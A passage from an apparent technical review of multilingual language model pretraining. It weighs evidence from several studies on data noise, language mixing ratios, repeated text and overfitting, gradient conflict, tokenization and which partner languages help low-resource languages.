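Noise is a plausible cause of the increase in loss, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Going from 25 languages to 400 at T = 3.3 also cut the text of the 25 largest languages from 60 billion tokens to 22 billion, which would raise their loss even if the added text were perfect. In a second set of runs, Foroutan and colleagues enlarged the total budget whenever they added languages, so the languages already in the mixture kept their text. The loss under temperature sampling then rose less, so displaced text probably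 accounts for part of the original increase. The rest could come from noise, competition for capacity, or the many passes over small corpora. Separating these causes would require training on cleaned and uncleaned versions of the text in the same small languages.

There is good evidence that the text is noisy. Chung and colleagues report that only 40% of the documents labelled as Marathi in mC4 were well-formed Marathi. Half were in other languages, and the rest weren't language at all. Keeping only documents whose language a classifier identified with high confidence removed 86% of the Welsh ones.

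Several experiments with larger languages suggest that noisy data in one language can affect performance in another. *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* finds that unequal data quality is a major cause of losses from sharing. Filtering the French, German and Chinese text reduced the gap between bilingual and monolingual models to 1%. *Insights from Multilingual Curation* (2026) reports that better English data raised scores in 12 of 13 other languages, by an average of 3.9%, and that better data in other languages raised English scores by 1.2%.

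*Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* compares English–Russian and English–Chinese models trained on the same English text. Adding more Russian text kept improving the model's Russian, while adding more Chinese text soon stopped improving its Chinese and harmed its English more. The developers blame the quality of the Chinese text, but Chinese also differs from English more than Russian does in script and vocabulary, which could explain the result too. None of these experiments covers a language with only a few million tokens.

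### The smallest languages in the 400-language test

The results from Foroutan and colleagues give little evidence on whether the smallest languages gain or lose. They report average loss for the 25, 50, 100 and 200 languages with the most text. The 200 smallest languages appear in training but not in these averages, so the averages don't show whether those languages did better with 38 million tokens at T = 3.3 than with 50,000 under natural proportions. In another experiment, they varied the share of 1,789 small languages from 6% to 33% of training, but the results they present are for English.

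The averages are also weighted. A typical language ranked between 101st and 200th supplies about 0.0015% of the non-English text under natural proportions. If the weights follow the amount of text, a full-point rise in that language's loss would raise the average by only 0.000015. The average could therefore barely change even if the model became much worse, or much better, at dozens of small languages.

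The study also has no monolingual baselines, so even an unchanged loss in Icelandic, for example, wouldn't show whether a model trained only on Icelandic would have done better. The experiment is good evidence that adding hundreds of small languages does little harm to large and medium-sized ones in a model of this size. The monolingual comparisons by Chang and colleagues are more informative about the small languages, even though their models are far smaller.

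With 25 languages, English had 40 billion tokens and nearly the same loss under natural proportions (2.678) and temperature sampling (2.675). But its average benchmark score was 50.1% under natural proportions and 43.2% under temperature sampling. Foroutan and colleagues suggest that English benefits from the larger amount of German and French under natural proportions. If so, its loss should also have been lower under natural proportions, but it was not.

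### When one language dominates

Temperature sampling and UniMax both make shares more equal, on the assumption that this helps the smaller languages. But Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) found in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* that a small language can sometimes benefit from being trained alongside a dominant one.

They began with an artificial copy of English, made by giving every token a duplicate and writing each text in either the originals or the duplicates. The two "languages" have the same grammar and meanings but no tokens in common, so a model has to learn that they match. They trained 85-million-parameter models on a total of 1.2 billion tokens and calculated each language's token efficiency, which is the number of tokens a monolingual model would need to perform equally well, divided by the number of tokens in that language in the training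 data. A value above 1 means positive transfer.

| Partner of English | Partner has 50% of training | Partner has 10% of training |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of English | 0.89 | 2.08 |
| French, separate vocabularies | 0.82 | 1.05 |
| French, shared vocabulary | 0.88 | 1.27 |

When the copy and its partner got equal shares of training, the copy did worse than it would have done alone, even though its partner was the same language in a different form. When the copy got a tenth of training, its 120 million tokens had the same effect as about 250 million.

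Corpus size could explain some of this. The language with the smaller share also has less text, 120 million tokens instead of 600 million, and Chang and colleagues found that languages with less text gain more from sharing. The results with ten copies of English are harder to explain that way. When all ten had equal shares, each had 120 million tokens and a perplexity of about 35.7. When one copy took half of training, the others had only 67 million tokens each, roughly half as much as before, but their perplexity improved to 33.4.

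Schäfer and colleagues think a dominant language makes the model more likely to reuse what it has learned instead of learning each language separately. In the two-copy experiment, matching tokens had more similar internal representations with a 90/10 split than with a 50/50 split. Their cosine similarity was 0.28 compared with 0.02, where 1 means two representations point in the same direction.

The evidence from real languages is weaker. French gained when it made up a tenth of training, and it gained more in a larger model, but the gain shrank with longer training and eventually became a loss. The researchers found no sign that French and English representations became more similar under unequal shares, and they describe the role of imbalance in real languages as inconclusive. French and English are closely related and well documented, so the result may not carry over to a language like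 Yoruba. Still, it is a reason to doubt that equal shares are always best for the smaller language.

### Introducing languages in stages

Shares can also change during training. A developer might start with a few large languages and add the rest later, hoping that the model will learn general patterns first, with less interference. Foroutan and colleagues tested this with four 3-billion-parameter models. The first trained on all the languages from the start. The second trained only on English for the first quarter of training. The third also started with only English, then added Arabic, Chinese and Russian after a quarter of training and the remaining languages at the halfway point. The fourth started with English, Arabic, Chinese and Russian and added the others after a quarter of training.

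All four models ended with about the same average loss in the languages outside the initial four. Each time new languages entered, the loss in the earlier ones rose and then recovered. English did better in some of the staged models, but only because they read more English. Foroutan and colleagues conclude that staging doesn't reduce interference. Staging may still have a small advantage, because if the total budget was the same, the models that read more English read less text in other languages, yet did no worse in them.

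Schäfer and colleagues avoided this difficulty by giving each language half of the total but switching their shares from 90/10 to 10/90 midway through training. With two copies of English, the copy that had the larger share in the second half improved from a perplexity of 26.1 to 24.4, and the other was slightly worse at 26.5. With English and French, both languages did worse than under a constant 50/50 split.

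*Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* reports a better result from changing the language mix during training. A model trained on 37% English at first and about 70% later caught up in English with a model trained on over 70% throughout, and it stayed ahead in the other languages. But it had also been trained on more text in those languages, which could explain its lead even if the order made no difference.

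Introducing a language late in training can still be useful if the model would otherwise leave it out. mmBERT's training expanded to 1,833 languages only for the last 100 billion tokens. *mmBERT* (2025) reports rapid gains on question answering in Faroese and Tigrinya (which the paper calls Tigray), the two late additions with suitable tests. The paper compares different training mixtures for the final phase, so it shows that a language can gain from a late start, but not whether it would have gained more if included from the beginning.

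## Repeated text, overfitting and help from a larger language

Raising a small language's share of training repeats its text more often but adds no new text, and with temperature sampling a model may train on the same corpus hundreds of times. A monolingual model of a small language has only that corpus to train on. In early passes it learns patterns that also hold in other text, such as word endings and common phrases. Later it can lower its training loss further only by memorising particular sentences. This makes its predictions worse on sentences it hasn't seen, so the loss on held-out text levels off and then rises while the training loss keeps falling. Researchers call this overfitting.

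Text in a partner language can slow overfitting. Updates on the partner text change the parameters between passes over the small corpus, which probably makes it harder for the model to memorise individual sentences. The partner text may also contain facts that the small corpus lacks. Sharing can therefore help a language with little text even if the partner takes up some of the model's capacity.

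### Swahili and Telugu during training

Wang and colleagues saw this happen in Swahili but not in Telugu. The monolingual Swahili model's perplexity on held-out text began to rise after what were probably dozens of passes over its corpus, and the model lost its early lead over the bilingual one.

In this experiment, Swahili shows interference if training stops early and positive transfer if it stops later. Part of the bilingual model's final lead came from the baseline getting worse after it reached its lowest perplexity, so a fair test compares each model at its best point.

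### What a repeated token is worth

The main scaling law that Longpre and colleagues fitted, unlike their law for the number of languages, discounts repeated text. It converts the training tokens in a language into a smaller amount of "effective" data:

S = D, if D ≤ U

S = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ], if D > U

Here U is the language's unique data and D is the number of tokens the model reads, counting repeats, so D/U is the number of passes. The constant λ sets how fast repeated text loses its value. During the first pass, every token counts in full. As the number of passes grows, the exponential term shrinks towards zero and S approaches its upper limit, U × (1 + 1/λ).

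The next table applies the formula to a corpus of 10 million tokens, using two invented values of λ.

| Passes | Effective tokens, λ = 0.1 | Effective tokens, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10M | 10M |
| 2 | 19.5M | 17.9M |
| 5 | 43M | 27M |
| 20 | 95M | 30M |
| 100 | 110M | 30M |
| No limit | 110M | 30M |

With λ = 0.1, a second pass adds almost as much as new text, but the 20th adds only about 16% as much as the first. Under this formula, the 685 passes such a language needed in the earlier 40-language example would be worth at most 110 million tokens of new text.

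The full law then adds the effective data from other languages, each multiplied by a transfer weight. Suppose 10 billion tokens of fresh English have a weight of 0.01 (also invented), so they count as 100 million tokens of the target language. This addition matters much less to a language with more text. The corpus of 10 million tokens is already at its ceiling of 110 million effective tokens, and the English nearly doubles that. A corpus of 1 billion tokens read ten times already has 6.9 billion effective tokens, and the same English adds 1.4%.

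Counting the text in other languages makes the law far more accurate. In multilingual runs held out from the fitting, the law explained 70% of the variation in loss when it used only the target language's tokens, and 98% when it included the other languages. These are averages over eight languages, of which only Hindi and Swahili are short of text. Effective data in the formula can level off but never fall, so the law can't describe a model that gets worse with more passes over a very small corpus, as the Swahili one did.

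### Arabic with and without English

In *Mix, Don't Tune*, Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026) measured how much a partner language helps when the target text is repeated. They used 200 million tokens of Arabic, from a web corpus of about 55 billion, as a stand-in for a low-resource language. Over roughly 1,000 training runs, they compared models trained on this Arabic alone with models trained on both Arabic and English, at sizes from 150 million to 1.43 billion parameters. The monolingual models made up to 100 passes over the Arabic. In the bilingual runs, no English text was repeated, and the researchers varied the maximum number of Arabic passes from 1 to 100.

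Jeha and colleagues also tested whether better training settings could substitute for English. They tried 25 combinations of learning rate (the size of each update) and weight decay, which limits memorisation by shrinking the parameters slightly at every step. Tuning matters for the comparison because a badly tuned monolingual baseline could by itself make sharing look useful.

The table gives the lowest loss on held-out Arabic, with the number of passes at which each model reached it.

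| Model | Arabic alone | Arabic alone, tuned | With English, not tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 380M | 3.209 (27 passes) | 3.169 (47) | 3.027 (20) |
| 600M | 3.144 (21) | 3.116 (39) | 2.870 (20) |
| 1.43B | 3.089 (7) | 2.995 (23) | 2.692 (77) |

Adding English data lowered the loss much more than tuning did, and its advantage grew with model size. In the largest model, adding English reduced the loss by 12.9% and tuning reduced it by 3.1%. A bilingual model with 600 million parameters predicted Arabic better than a tuned monolingual model more than twice its size.

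Adding English limited overfitting. Without English, the untuned 1.43-billion-parameter model was at its best after 7 passes over the Arabic text and then got worse, but with English it kept improving for 77 passes. The 600-million-parameter model made about 20 passes with or without English and still had a much lower loss with it, so the benefit doesn't come only from more passes over the Arabic.

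The largest untuned bilingual model took much more computing than the monolingual one, reaching its best point after training on about 75 billion tokens, compared with 1.4 billion. Using the extra computing for more passes over the Arabic text would have made the monolingual model worse.

At 150 million parameters, adding English didn't help, and the best model was trained only on Arabic. However, the bilingual runs at that size had a total budget of only 2.3 billion tokens, while the monolingual model was at its best after 69 passes through the Arabic data, or 13.8 billion tokens. English might have helped if the bilingual model had trained for as long.

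### How much Arabic the English was worth

Jeha and colleagues trained monolingual models on seven Arabic corpora of 25 million to 2 billion tokens to express these gains as an amount of text. The table shows the results for three of the four model sizes, again with the best number of passes in brackets.

| Arabic corpus | 150M parameters | 600M | 1.43B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25M tokens | 4.70 (100) | 4.14 (55) | 4.26 (24) |
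| 50M | 4.06 (100) | 3.66 (100) | 3.59 (35) |
| 100M | 3.63 (95) | 3.41 (28) | 3.31 (12) |
| 200M | 3.37 (69) | 3.14 (21) | 3.09 (7) |
| 500M | 3.11 (60) | 2.82 (14) | 2.71 (8) |
| 1B | 3.01 (31) | 2.63 (15) | 2.51 (6) |
| 2B | 2.99 (15) | 2.48 (25) | 2.36 (8) |

Larger models generally overfit after fewer passes over the data. With 25 million tokens, the largest model did worse than the one with 600 million parameters, so a bigger monolingual model isn't always better when text is scarce.

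Jeha and colleagues fitted a line to these results for each model size, in which the loss falls steadily each time the corpus doubles. They used the lines to estimate how much Arabic a monolingual model would need to match a bilingual one. They did the same with accuracy on ARC Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions that they machine-translated from English.

| Model with 200M Arabic tokens plus English | Equivalent Arabic, by loss | Equivalent Arabic, by science questions | Same, with bilingual settings tuned |
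|---|---|---|---|
| 380M | 420M | 400M | 420M |
| 600M | 520M | 620M | 1.3B |
| 1.43B | 640M | 1.6B | 2.7B |

Adding English lowered loss about as much as doubling or tripling the Arabic corpus. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because the fitted line doesn't pass exactly through the results. Interpolating between neighbouring corpus sizes gives about 350, 430 and 530 million tokens. Even so, the benefit is much larger than the 33% that Chang and colleagues found for 1-million-token corpora in far smaller models.

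The estimates based on science questions are less certain. The figure of 2.7 billion tokens comes from extending the line beyond the largest corpus that Jeha and colleagues trained on. It also compares a tuned bilingual model with untuned monolingual ones, so 1.6 billion is the fairer estimate. For the largest model, a change of one percentage point in accuracy shifts the estimate by nearly half. The scores are also low. Guessing gives 25%, and the untuned model scored 33.6% with Arabic alone and 40.0% with English added.

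English may still help more with answering questions than with predicting text. Two hundred million tokens of Arabic web pages contain a limited amount of science, and the English pages contain much more. Predicting held-out Arabic from the same source rarely requires that knowledge. Jeha and colleagues conclude that the loss alone understates the value of a partner language. But because the questions were written in English, they may favour knowledge common in English text. A test of Arabic literature or local law might show a much smaller gain.

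### Swahili, Yoruba, Amharic and Igbo

Sedova, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions*, tested English as a partner for four languages that actually have little text. Their mixture was 97.5% English and 2.5% target language, a ratio they chose in trials with German. They also tried a simple method called LINK, which replaces random English words with translations from Wiktionary, a free online dictionary, before training and leaves the target-language text unchanged. The altered text puts words from both languages in the same context, though it isn't well-formed in either.

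One version of LINK makes replacements in 90% of the English text, and the other makes them only in the part about science. The table gives the average score on the tests available in each language, for models with 1.3 billion parameters. The tests differ between languages, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Language | Unique tokens | Alone | With English | LINK, most of the English | LINK, science only |
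|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 96M | 38.2 | 40.0 | 40.7 | 38.7 |
| Igbo | 146M | 60.1 | 61.6 | 60.4 | 60.4 |
| Amharic | 435M | 44.7 | 42.1 | 41.6 | 40.9 |
| Swahili | 672M | 47.8 | 48.5 | 48.5 | 50.1 |

Three of the four languages gained from English, by 0.7 to 1.8 points, while Amharic lost 2.6 points. Replacing words improved the best score in Swahili and Yoruba but not in Igbo or Amharic. Sedova and colleagues suggest that Amharic gains less because its script and structure differ so much from those of English. The ratio chosen for German may also be a poor fit for Amharic.

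The results were less consistent in models with 345 million parameters. Adding English raised the Igbo score by 6.0 points but lowered Yoruba by 3.3 and Amharic by 1.2, and made almost no difference to Swahili. Replacing words in most of the English text brought the Yoruba score back up to 39.7, above its monolingual score of 38.1. A mixture with so much English seems riskier for a small model, though four languages are too few to say how much this depends on the language.

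Dictionary size may limit how much word replacement helps. Wiktionary supplied about 48,000 entries for German but only 4,197 for Swahili, and fewer still for the other three. When Sedova and colleagues cut the German dictionary to a tenth of its size, close to the Swahili one, the benefit shrank. Replacing words can also lower English scores. In the German experiment, the version that altered most of the English raised the average German score from 43.5 to 44.5 but lowered the English score from 56.2 to 54.5. Restricting the changes to science text avoided the loss in English and still raised German to 44.0.

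### Where the benefit fades

If partner text helps mainly by making up for a shortage, it should help less as the target corpus grows. Binyamin and Sulem repeated their French–English comparison with four times as much text, which allows a rough check. The table shows RoBERTa's French scores after training on Wikipedia, with English again taking up half of the bilingual corpus.

| French test | 2.5M tokens: French alone → with English | 10M tokens: French alone → with English |
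|---|---|---|
| Question answering (SQuAD) | 13.7 → 30.5 | 33.8 → 31.1 |
| Question answering (QAMR) | 32.4 → 40.9 | 44.9 → 44.8 |
| Question answering (QASRL) | 65.1 → 69.7 | 70.6 → 69.1 |
| Textual entailment | 65.5 → 66.1 | 67.9 → 67.9 |
| Grammar | 53.2 → 54.0 | 57.5 → 54.0 |

French gained on every test at 2.5 million tokens but on none at 10 million, where it lost 3.5 points in grammar. This fits the idea that the benefit fades, but the paper is inconsistent about how much French the larger bilingual corpus contained. Its description gives 5 million tokens, while a caption gives 1.25 million words. If the caption is right, the bilingual model had about an eighth as much French as the monolingual one, so its losses are weak evidence about the effect of English.

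Another result from the same study suggests that English may sometimes help simply because it makes the training text more varied. BabyBERTa scored 28.3% in French entailment, worse than guessing, after training on child-directed speech alone. When Binyamin and Sulem replaced half of that speech with French Wikipedia, it scored 60.4%, close to the 61.7% it reached when trained on French and English Wikipedia. A second kind of French text therefore helped this model about as much as a second language did, though a model that starts below chance could gain a lot from almost any improvement in its training.

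The corpus size at which sharing stops helping depends on the size of the model. Chang and colleagues, whose models had at most 46 million parameters, found that sharing did harm at 100 million tokens even in the largest. Yet Arabic gained a good deal at 200 million tokens in models with 380 million parameters or more. A large model can overfit a corpus that a small one can't fully learn, and it also has more capacity to spare for a partner language. Similarly, Shaham and colleagues found that the switch from gain to loss in translation depended on model size relative to the amount of target-language data.

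Jeha and colleagues didn't test where the gain in Arabic ends, because all their bilingual models had 200 million Arabic tokens. Their monolingual results suggest that large models could gain well beyond that amount. Even with 2 billion tokens, the largest model performed best after only 8 passes over the data, so it was still overfitting and English might have helped.

### Do reduced languages stand in for small ones?

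Much of this evidence comes from large languages whose corpora researchers cut down to simulate small ones. This method gives good control, but a random sample of a large language's text is not much like all the text of a small language. The 200 million Arabic tokens come from a collection hundreds of times larger, so they probably cover many more topics and writers than a corpus of the same size that contains nearly everything a language has online.

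Sedova and colleagues tested both high-resource and low-resource languages with the same mixture. They cut German, French, Chinese and Hindi to about 340 million tokens each, within the size range of the four African corpora. In the 1.3-billion-parameter models, adding English raised the average score by 7.8 points in German and French, 5.5 in Chinese and 0.5 in Hindi. In the four low-resource languages, the score changed by between −2.6 and +1.8 points.

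A researcher who looked only at German, French and Chinese would expect far too large a gain for Yoruba or Amharic. But Hindi, which is also a reduced language, gained hardly anything. The tests also differ, since the reduced languages were tested on translated English questions, which may favour a model trained on English. The gap between the two groups could therefore come from the tests, the quality of the text or how much each language resembles English.

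Weak baselines also inflate the reduced-language gains. Trained only on German, the 1.3-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 58.1, about twice that of the 345-million-parameter model (29.4), which suggests severe overfitting. Adding English to the training data lowered the larger model's perplexity to 16.6. English clearly helped, but the improvement is much smaller when measured against the better monolingual model.

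In the smallest models, with 137 million parameters, adding English worsened German perplexity from 35.7 to 62.9. The bilingual model was trained on too little German to show whether the two languages interfered with each other. At the stated batch size and number of steps, it completed only about three quarters of one pass through its German corpus.

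## Which languages conflict, and where in the model

In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, sharing a model with English hurt Telugu but helped Swahili slightly. Corpus size can't explain the difference, but grammar, script, the way the tokenizer splits words, or the quality of the text might.

### Gradient conflict

At each training step, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if each parameter increased, and the training program moves each parameter in the direction that should lower the loss. Each language's text produces its own gradient. Two languages are in gradient conflict when an update that lowers the loss in one raises it in the other.

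Suppose a model has only two parameters, with a loss gradient of (1, 2) on a batch of Swahili text and (1, −1) on a batch of English. Lowering the first parameter would reduce the loss on both languages, but lowering the second would reduce the Swahili loss and raise the English loss. Multiplying the matching entries of the two gradients and adding the products gives 1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1. The negative total means that the languages conflict. An update on the English batch with a step size of 0.1 changes the parameters by (−0.1, +0.1), which lowers the English loss by about 0.2 and raises the Swahili loss by about 0.1.

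Researchers usually report the cosine similarity, which divides this total by the lengths of the two gradients so that it lies between −1 and 1. Here it is about −0.32.

Two languages whose gradients conflict can still both improve. If every update weights the two gradients equally, their average is (1, 0.5), and the loss falls by about 0.2 in Swahili and 0.05 in English. But if English supplies nine tenths of the text, the average is (1, −0.7), and the Swahili loss rises by about 0.04. The same conflict therefore does more harm to a language with a small share of the training text.

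Wang and colleagues measured gradients in an Arabic–English and a French–English model during the first half of training. Every ten steps, they compared the gradients of two batches, one in each language. As a control, they compared two English batches. Gradients from different languages were less similar than those from the two English batches, especially early in training, when the similarity between the two languages' gradients was negative. Arabic conflicted with English more than French did and also lost more from sharing.

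This experiment covers only two language pairs, neither of which includes a low-resource language, so it is weak evidence that conflict causes the losses. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), a review, describes gradient conflicts as common between distant languages, but it cites this same experiment. Measuring the gradients of Telugu and Swahili would have tested more directly why one lost and the other didn't.

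*Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Hoang, Zhao et al., 2026) found conflicts in much larger models, though during fine-tuning rather than pretraining. It used translations of the same 1,630 examples in eight languages, including Bengali and Swahili, so differences in subject matter can't explain the conflicts. In Llama 3, which has 8 billion parameters, the similarity between languages' gradients varied widely and was often negative. In Qwen3, which is the same size but handled these languages better before fine-tuning, the similarity was mostly positive, with occasional sharp conflicts. The amount of conflict may therefore depend on both the languages and how well the model already handles them.

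### Parameters that serve only one language

If two languages need different values for the same parameters, some parameters may come to serve only one of them. Wang and colleagues tested this by pruning, or switching off parts of a model. They froze a trained bilingual model and attached a switch to each group of parameters. For one language at a time, they trained the switches to turn off as many groups as possible while keeping the loss low. This gave each group a positive score if the language needed it and a negative score otherwise. A group is language-specific if only one of the two languages needs it.

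Two runs of the test on English gave almost identical scores, so the method is reliable. English also needed the groups that Arabic needed most. But it needed most of the groups that Arabic needed least, too, which suggests that those groups mainly served English.

The two languages had more in common in the lower layers than in the upper ones. They also shared more in the attention layers, which relate the tokens of a text to one another, than in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Hoang and colleagues also found conflicts concentrated in particular layers, but these could be early or late. They counted a layer as in conflict if any of the 28 language pairs had a negative similarity, which is a low threshold. The two studies also used different measures at different stages of training, so they don't settle which layers matter most.

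The pruning test shows that some parameters serve one language, but not that the other language suffers as a result. Giving each language its own copy of some layers provides better evidence. Separate feed-forward layers recovered most of Telugu's loss in entity recognition, while separate attention layers raised the score only from 76.2 to 77.4. This fits the pruning result, but judging by the published dimensions, the feed-forward layers have about twice as many parameters as the attention layers, so copying them also added more capacity.

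### How a shared vocabulary splits words

A tokenizer has a fixed number of vocabulary entries, which go mostly to pieces of text that occur often. In a corpus of a hundred languages, most words of a language with little text are too rare to get their own entry, so the tokenizer splits them into fragments. Multilingual BERT has 119,547 entries for 104 languages, or about 1,150 each if the languages shared none. A monolingual BERT model typically has around 30,000. The multilingual model therefore has to represent more words by combining fragments, and fewer words fit into its limited input.

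In *How Good is Your Tokenizer?*, Rust, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2020) argue that tokenization explains much of the apparent harm from sharing. They compared multilingual BERT with existing monolingual models in nine languages. The monolingual models outperformed it most in Arabic, Finnish, Korean and Turkish, where multilingual BERT's tokenizer split words into many more pieces. But those models had also trained on more text, from about twice as much in Korean to over 40 times as much in Turkish.

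To separate the two causes, Rust and colleagues trained two new monolingual models on Wikipedia text for each of Arabic, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean and Turkish, one with a tokenizer made for the language and one with multilingual BERT's tokenizer. They then froze all of multilingual BERT except the embedding layer, which stores a list of numbers for each vocabulary entry, and retrained that layer with each tokenizer. The table gives average scores, first with the shared tokenizer and then with the language's own.

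| Task | Monolingual model: shared → own tokenizer | Multilingual BERT: shared → own tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Entity recognition | 90.5 → 90.8 | 90.3 → 90.7 |
| Sentiment analysis | 90.6 → 91.9 | 90.7 → 90.9 |
| Question answering | 79.4 → 81.7 | 81.3 → 82.2 |
| Parsing | 81.6 → 82.0 | 81.7 → 82.3 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 96.1 → 96.2 | 95.9 → 95.9 |

The language's own tokenizer did better in 38 of 48 comparisons. With that tokenizer, multilingual BERT was within half a point of the new monolingual models on every task except sentiment analysis, where it was a point behind. Little sign of interference remained once the text and the tokenizer were the same. However, the retrained version of multilingual BERT had also received 250,000 extra training steps in the target language. The amount of text also mattered, because the older monolingual models, which were trained on more text, beat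 the new ones in 18 of 24 comparisons.

Rust and colleagues chose languages that already had monolingual models, so none is very short of text. A smaller language might lose more from a shared vocabulary, since it would have fewer entries of its own. It could still have a good tokenizer, because building one takes little text. Chang and colleagues found that tokenizers built from 10,000 lines included, on average, 93.7% of the 4,000 most frequent tokens in tokenizers built from 10 million lines.

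In *ATLAS*, Longpre and colleagues found that even models trained on a single language needed more compute to reach the same loss with a multilingual vocabulary than with one built for that language. The difference was largest in English, possibly because the multilingual vocabulary gave nearly equal weight to every language, whereas English is normally the best represented. How much a small language loses therefore depends partly on how the developer builds the vocabulary.

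Shared vocabulary entries can also help a model connect languages through cognates, words with a similar form and meaning in two languages, as *Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization* (2026) points out. False cognates, such as "gift", which means "poison" in German, can mislead the model. Vocabulary can't be the only cause of interference, though, since languages also lost performance in experiments that kept their tokenization fixed.

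### Transfer between 38 languages

Longpre and colleagues compiled transfer scores for every pairing of 38 languages in models with 2 billion parameters. A negative score means interference.

Some closely related languages helped each other, such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese, or Indonesian and Malay. But similarity mostly just reduced the harm. Pairs that share a script scored −0.23 on average, compared with −0.39 for pairs that don't. By the definition of the score, a model would need about 12% more target-language text when the script is shared and 20% more when it isn't. Sharing a language family also improved the score, but by less.

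Shared script and language family don't explain every good partner. In the main comparison of 30 languages, English was among the five best partners for 19 of them, French for 16 and Spanish for 13. Hebrew was among the best for 11, although it has its own script and few close relatives.

The benefit was often not mutual. Across all pairs, the effect of one language on another had almost no correlation with the effect in the other direction (−0.11). Languages that share a family and script, such as Russian and Ukrainian, usually had similar effects on each other, while pairs such as Chinese and Farsi did not. When a low-resource language is trained with another language, one could therefore gain while the other loses.

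Urdu and Pashto had significant negative transfer with all the other languages compared, including Hindi and Farsi. This is surprising because Urdu's grammar is almost the same as Hindi's. Hindi's different script might explain that conflict, but Farsi uses the Arabic script, as Urdu and Pashto do. If the scores are right, some low-resource languages may have no good partner among widely used languages.

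However, Longpre and colleagues estimated the scores for Urdu and Pashto without training a bilingual model in either language. They measured transfer directly only between ten languages, of which Hindi has the least text. To estimate the rest, they took a model already trained on about 420 languages, trained it further on one language at a time and recorded how the loss changed in the others. They then used the 90 directly measured scores to fit a statistical model that converts those changes into transfer scores.

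The estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in measured scores that Longpre and colleagues had left out of the fitting. But those scores came from the same ten languages, so the test doesn't show how accurate the method is for a language with far less text. Training on only one language can also make a model forget another, which is less likely when it trains on both throughout. The results for Urdu and Pashto are a reason to train bilingual models in those languages, but they aren't good evidence that shared training harms either language.

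The direct measurements are more reliable. The difference between a good pair, such as Spanish helping Portuguese, and a bad one, such as English interfering with Chinese, appeared early and changed little with further training. The scores of bad pairs were closer to zero in larger models, as the capacity explanation predicts.

### Equal amounts of text, unequal losses

Even when Alastruey and colleagues gave every language the same number of text samples, low-resource languages lost more from being trained with a partner language and did more harm to their partners. They think data quality is the likely reason. Noisy text is harder to learn from, so a model that already predicts a language poorly may get worse at it more easily when it also has to learn another. Difficulty with the noisy language could also make the model learn the partner less well.

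This is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure quality or fully equalise quantity. Each language had the same number of sentences but not the same number of tokens, and the tokenizer covers some languages better than others. Alastruey and colleagues mention both differences as possible reasons for the higher loss in some languages.

Training length could also explain the result, since the bilingual models trained for fewer steps on each language. A language that takes longer to learn would lose more from the shorter training, even if the other language had no effect. Noisy text could slow learning, but so could a poor tokenizer or complicated word endings.

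Script may also contribute. Languages that share a script interfered with each other less, but at least nine of the low-resource languages, including Georgian, Lao and Amharic, have no same-script partner in the experiment to improve their average. Among the high-resource languages in that analysis, this is true only of Greek, Thai and Korean.

Comparing different partners for the same target language is more convincing, because the target language's text and the total number of steps stay the same. Alastruey and colleagues used results from small two-layer models to choose partners for 24-layer models. On a task of recognising what a user is asking for, Greek averaged 42.7% with two partners that had done little harm in the small models and 40.2% with two that had done a lot. The averages for Burmese were 51.0% and 50.2%. The choice mattered less when they added four partners at once, with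 Greek scoring 36.4% with less harmful partners and 36.2% with more harmful ones.

A better test of data quality is to improve a language's text without changing the language. *ÜberWeb: Insights from Multilingual Curation* (2026) did this with 3-billion-parameter models trained on 60 billion tokens, half in English and half in one of 13 other languages. Improving only the English text raised scores in the other languages by an average of 3.9%, as mentioned earlier, while improving both halves raised them by 16.9%. Most of the gain therefore came from better text in the target language.

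DatologyAI, the company behind the study, specialises in curating training data. It concludes that the curse of multilinguality comes from correctable flaws in the data, not from fundamental limits on capacity. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it has no monolingual baselines. Better text would also improve a monolingual model, so a higher score doesn't show less interference. Besides removing noise, the curation used a language model to rewrite documents. Hindi had the least text of the 13 languages, but still had about 25 billion tokens available.

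Foroutan and colleagues also blame noisy text, but they consider limited capacity part of the cause too. This fits the evidence better than blaming noisy text alone, since larger models reduce interference even when the data stays the same.

### Do similar languages make better partners?

*The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* summarizes the common view that interference increases with the distance between languages. The large experiments partly support this view, but their results differ on which kind of similarity matters.

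| Study | Models and target text | Similarity linked to better results | Similarity with little or no link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Up to 46M parameters, 1M tokens | Grammar | Vocabulary and geography, after accounting for grammar |
| Longpre and colleagues | 2B parameters, 42B tokens | Script and, to a lesser extent, family | – |
| Alastruey and colleagues | Two layers, 1M text samples | Script | Family |

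Chang and colleagues scored partner languages on their similarity to the target language in grammar, geography and vocabulary. They measured grammar from a database of linguistic features, geography from where people speak the languages, and vocabulary from the number of tokens the two languages' tokenizers share. With 1 million tokens of target text, all three kinds of similarity correlated with better performance, but grammar had the highest correlation, at 0.49 compared with about 0.34 for the others. Grammar alone accounted for 24.2% of the variation in performance, and adding vocabulary and geography raised this only to 26.4%.

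Longpre and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite. Because script had a larger effect than language family, they suggest that languages help each other mainly through shared written forms and pieces of words, and less through deeper similarities in grammar.

Tokenization may explain part of the disagreement. Chang and colleagues used separate tokenizers, which could split the same word differently in the target and partner languages. An ordinary shared tokenizer would split it the same way in both, which could make the words the languages share more useful. The English–French experiment by Schäfer and colleagues supports this, since French did better with a shared vocabulary than with a separate one.

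The different kinds of similarity also tend to occur together. Spanish and Portuguese have the same script, related vocabularies and similar grammar, so it is hard to separate these effects by comparing existing languages. In Chang and colleagues' results, a language with similar partners might also differ in other ways, such as having cleaner text. They acknowledge that grammatical similarity may be partly a stand-in for common ancestry, although Alastruey and colleagues found no benefit from pairing languages of the same family.

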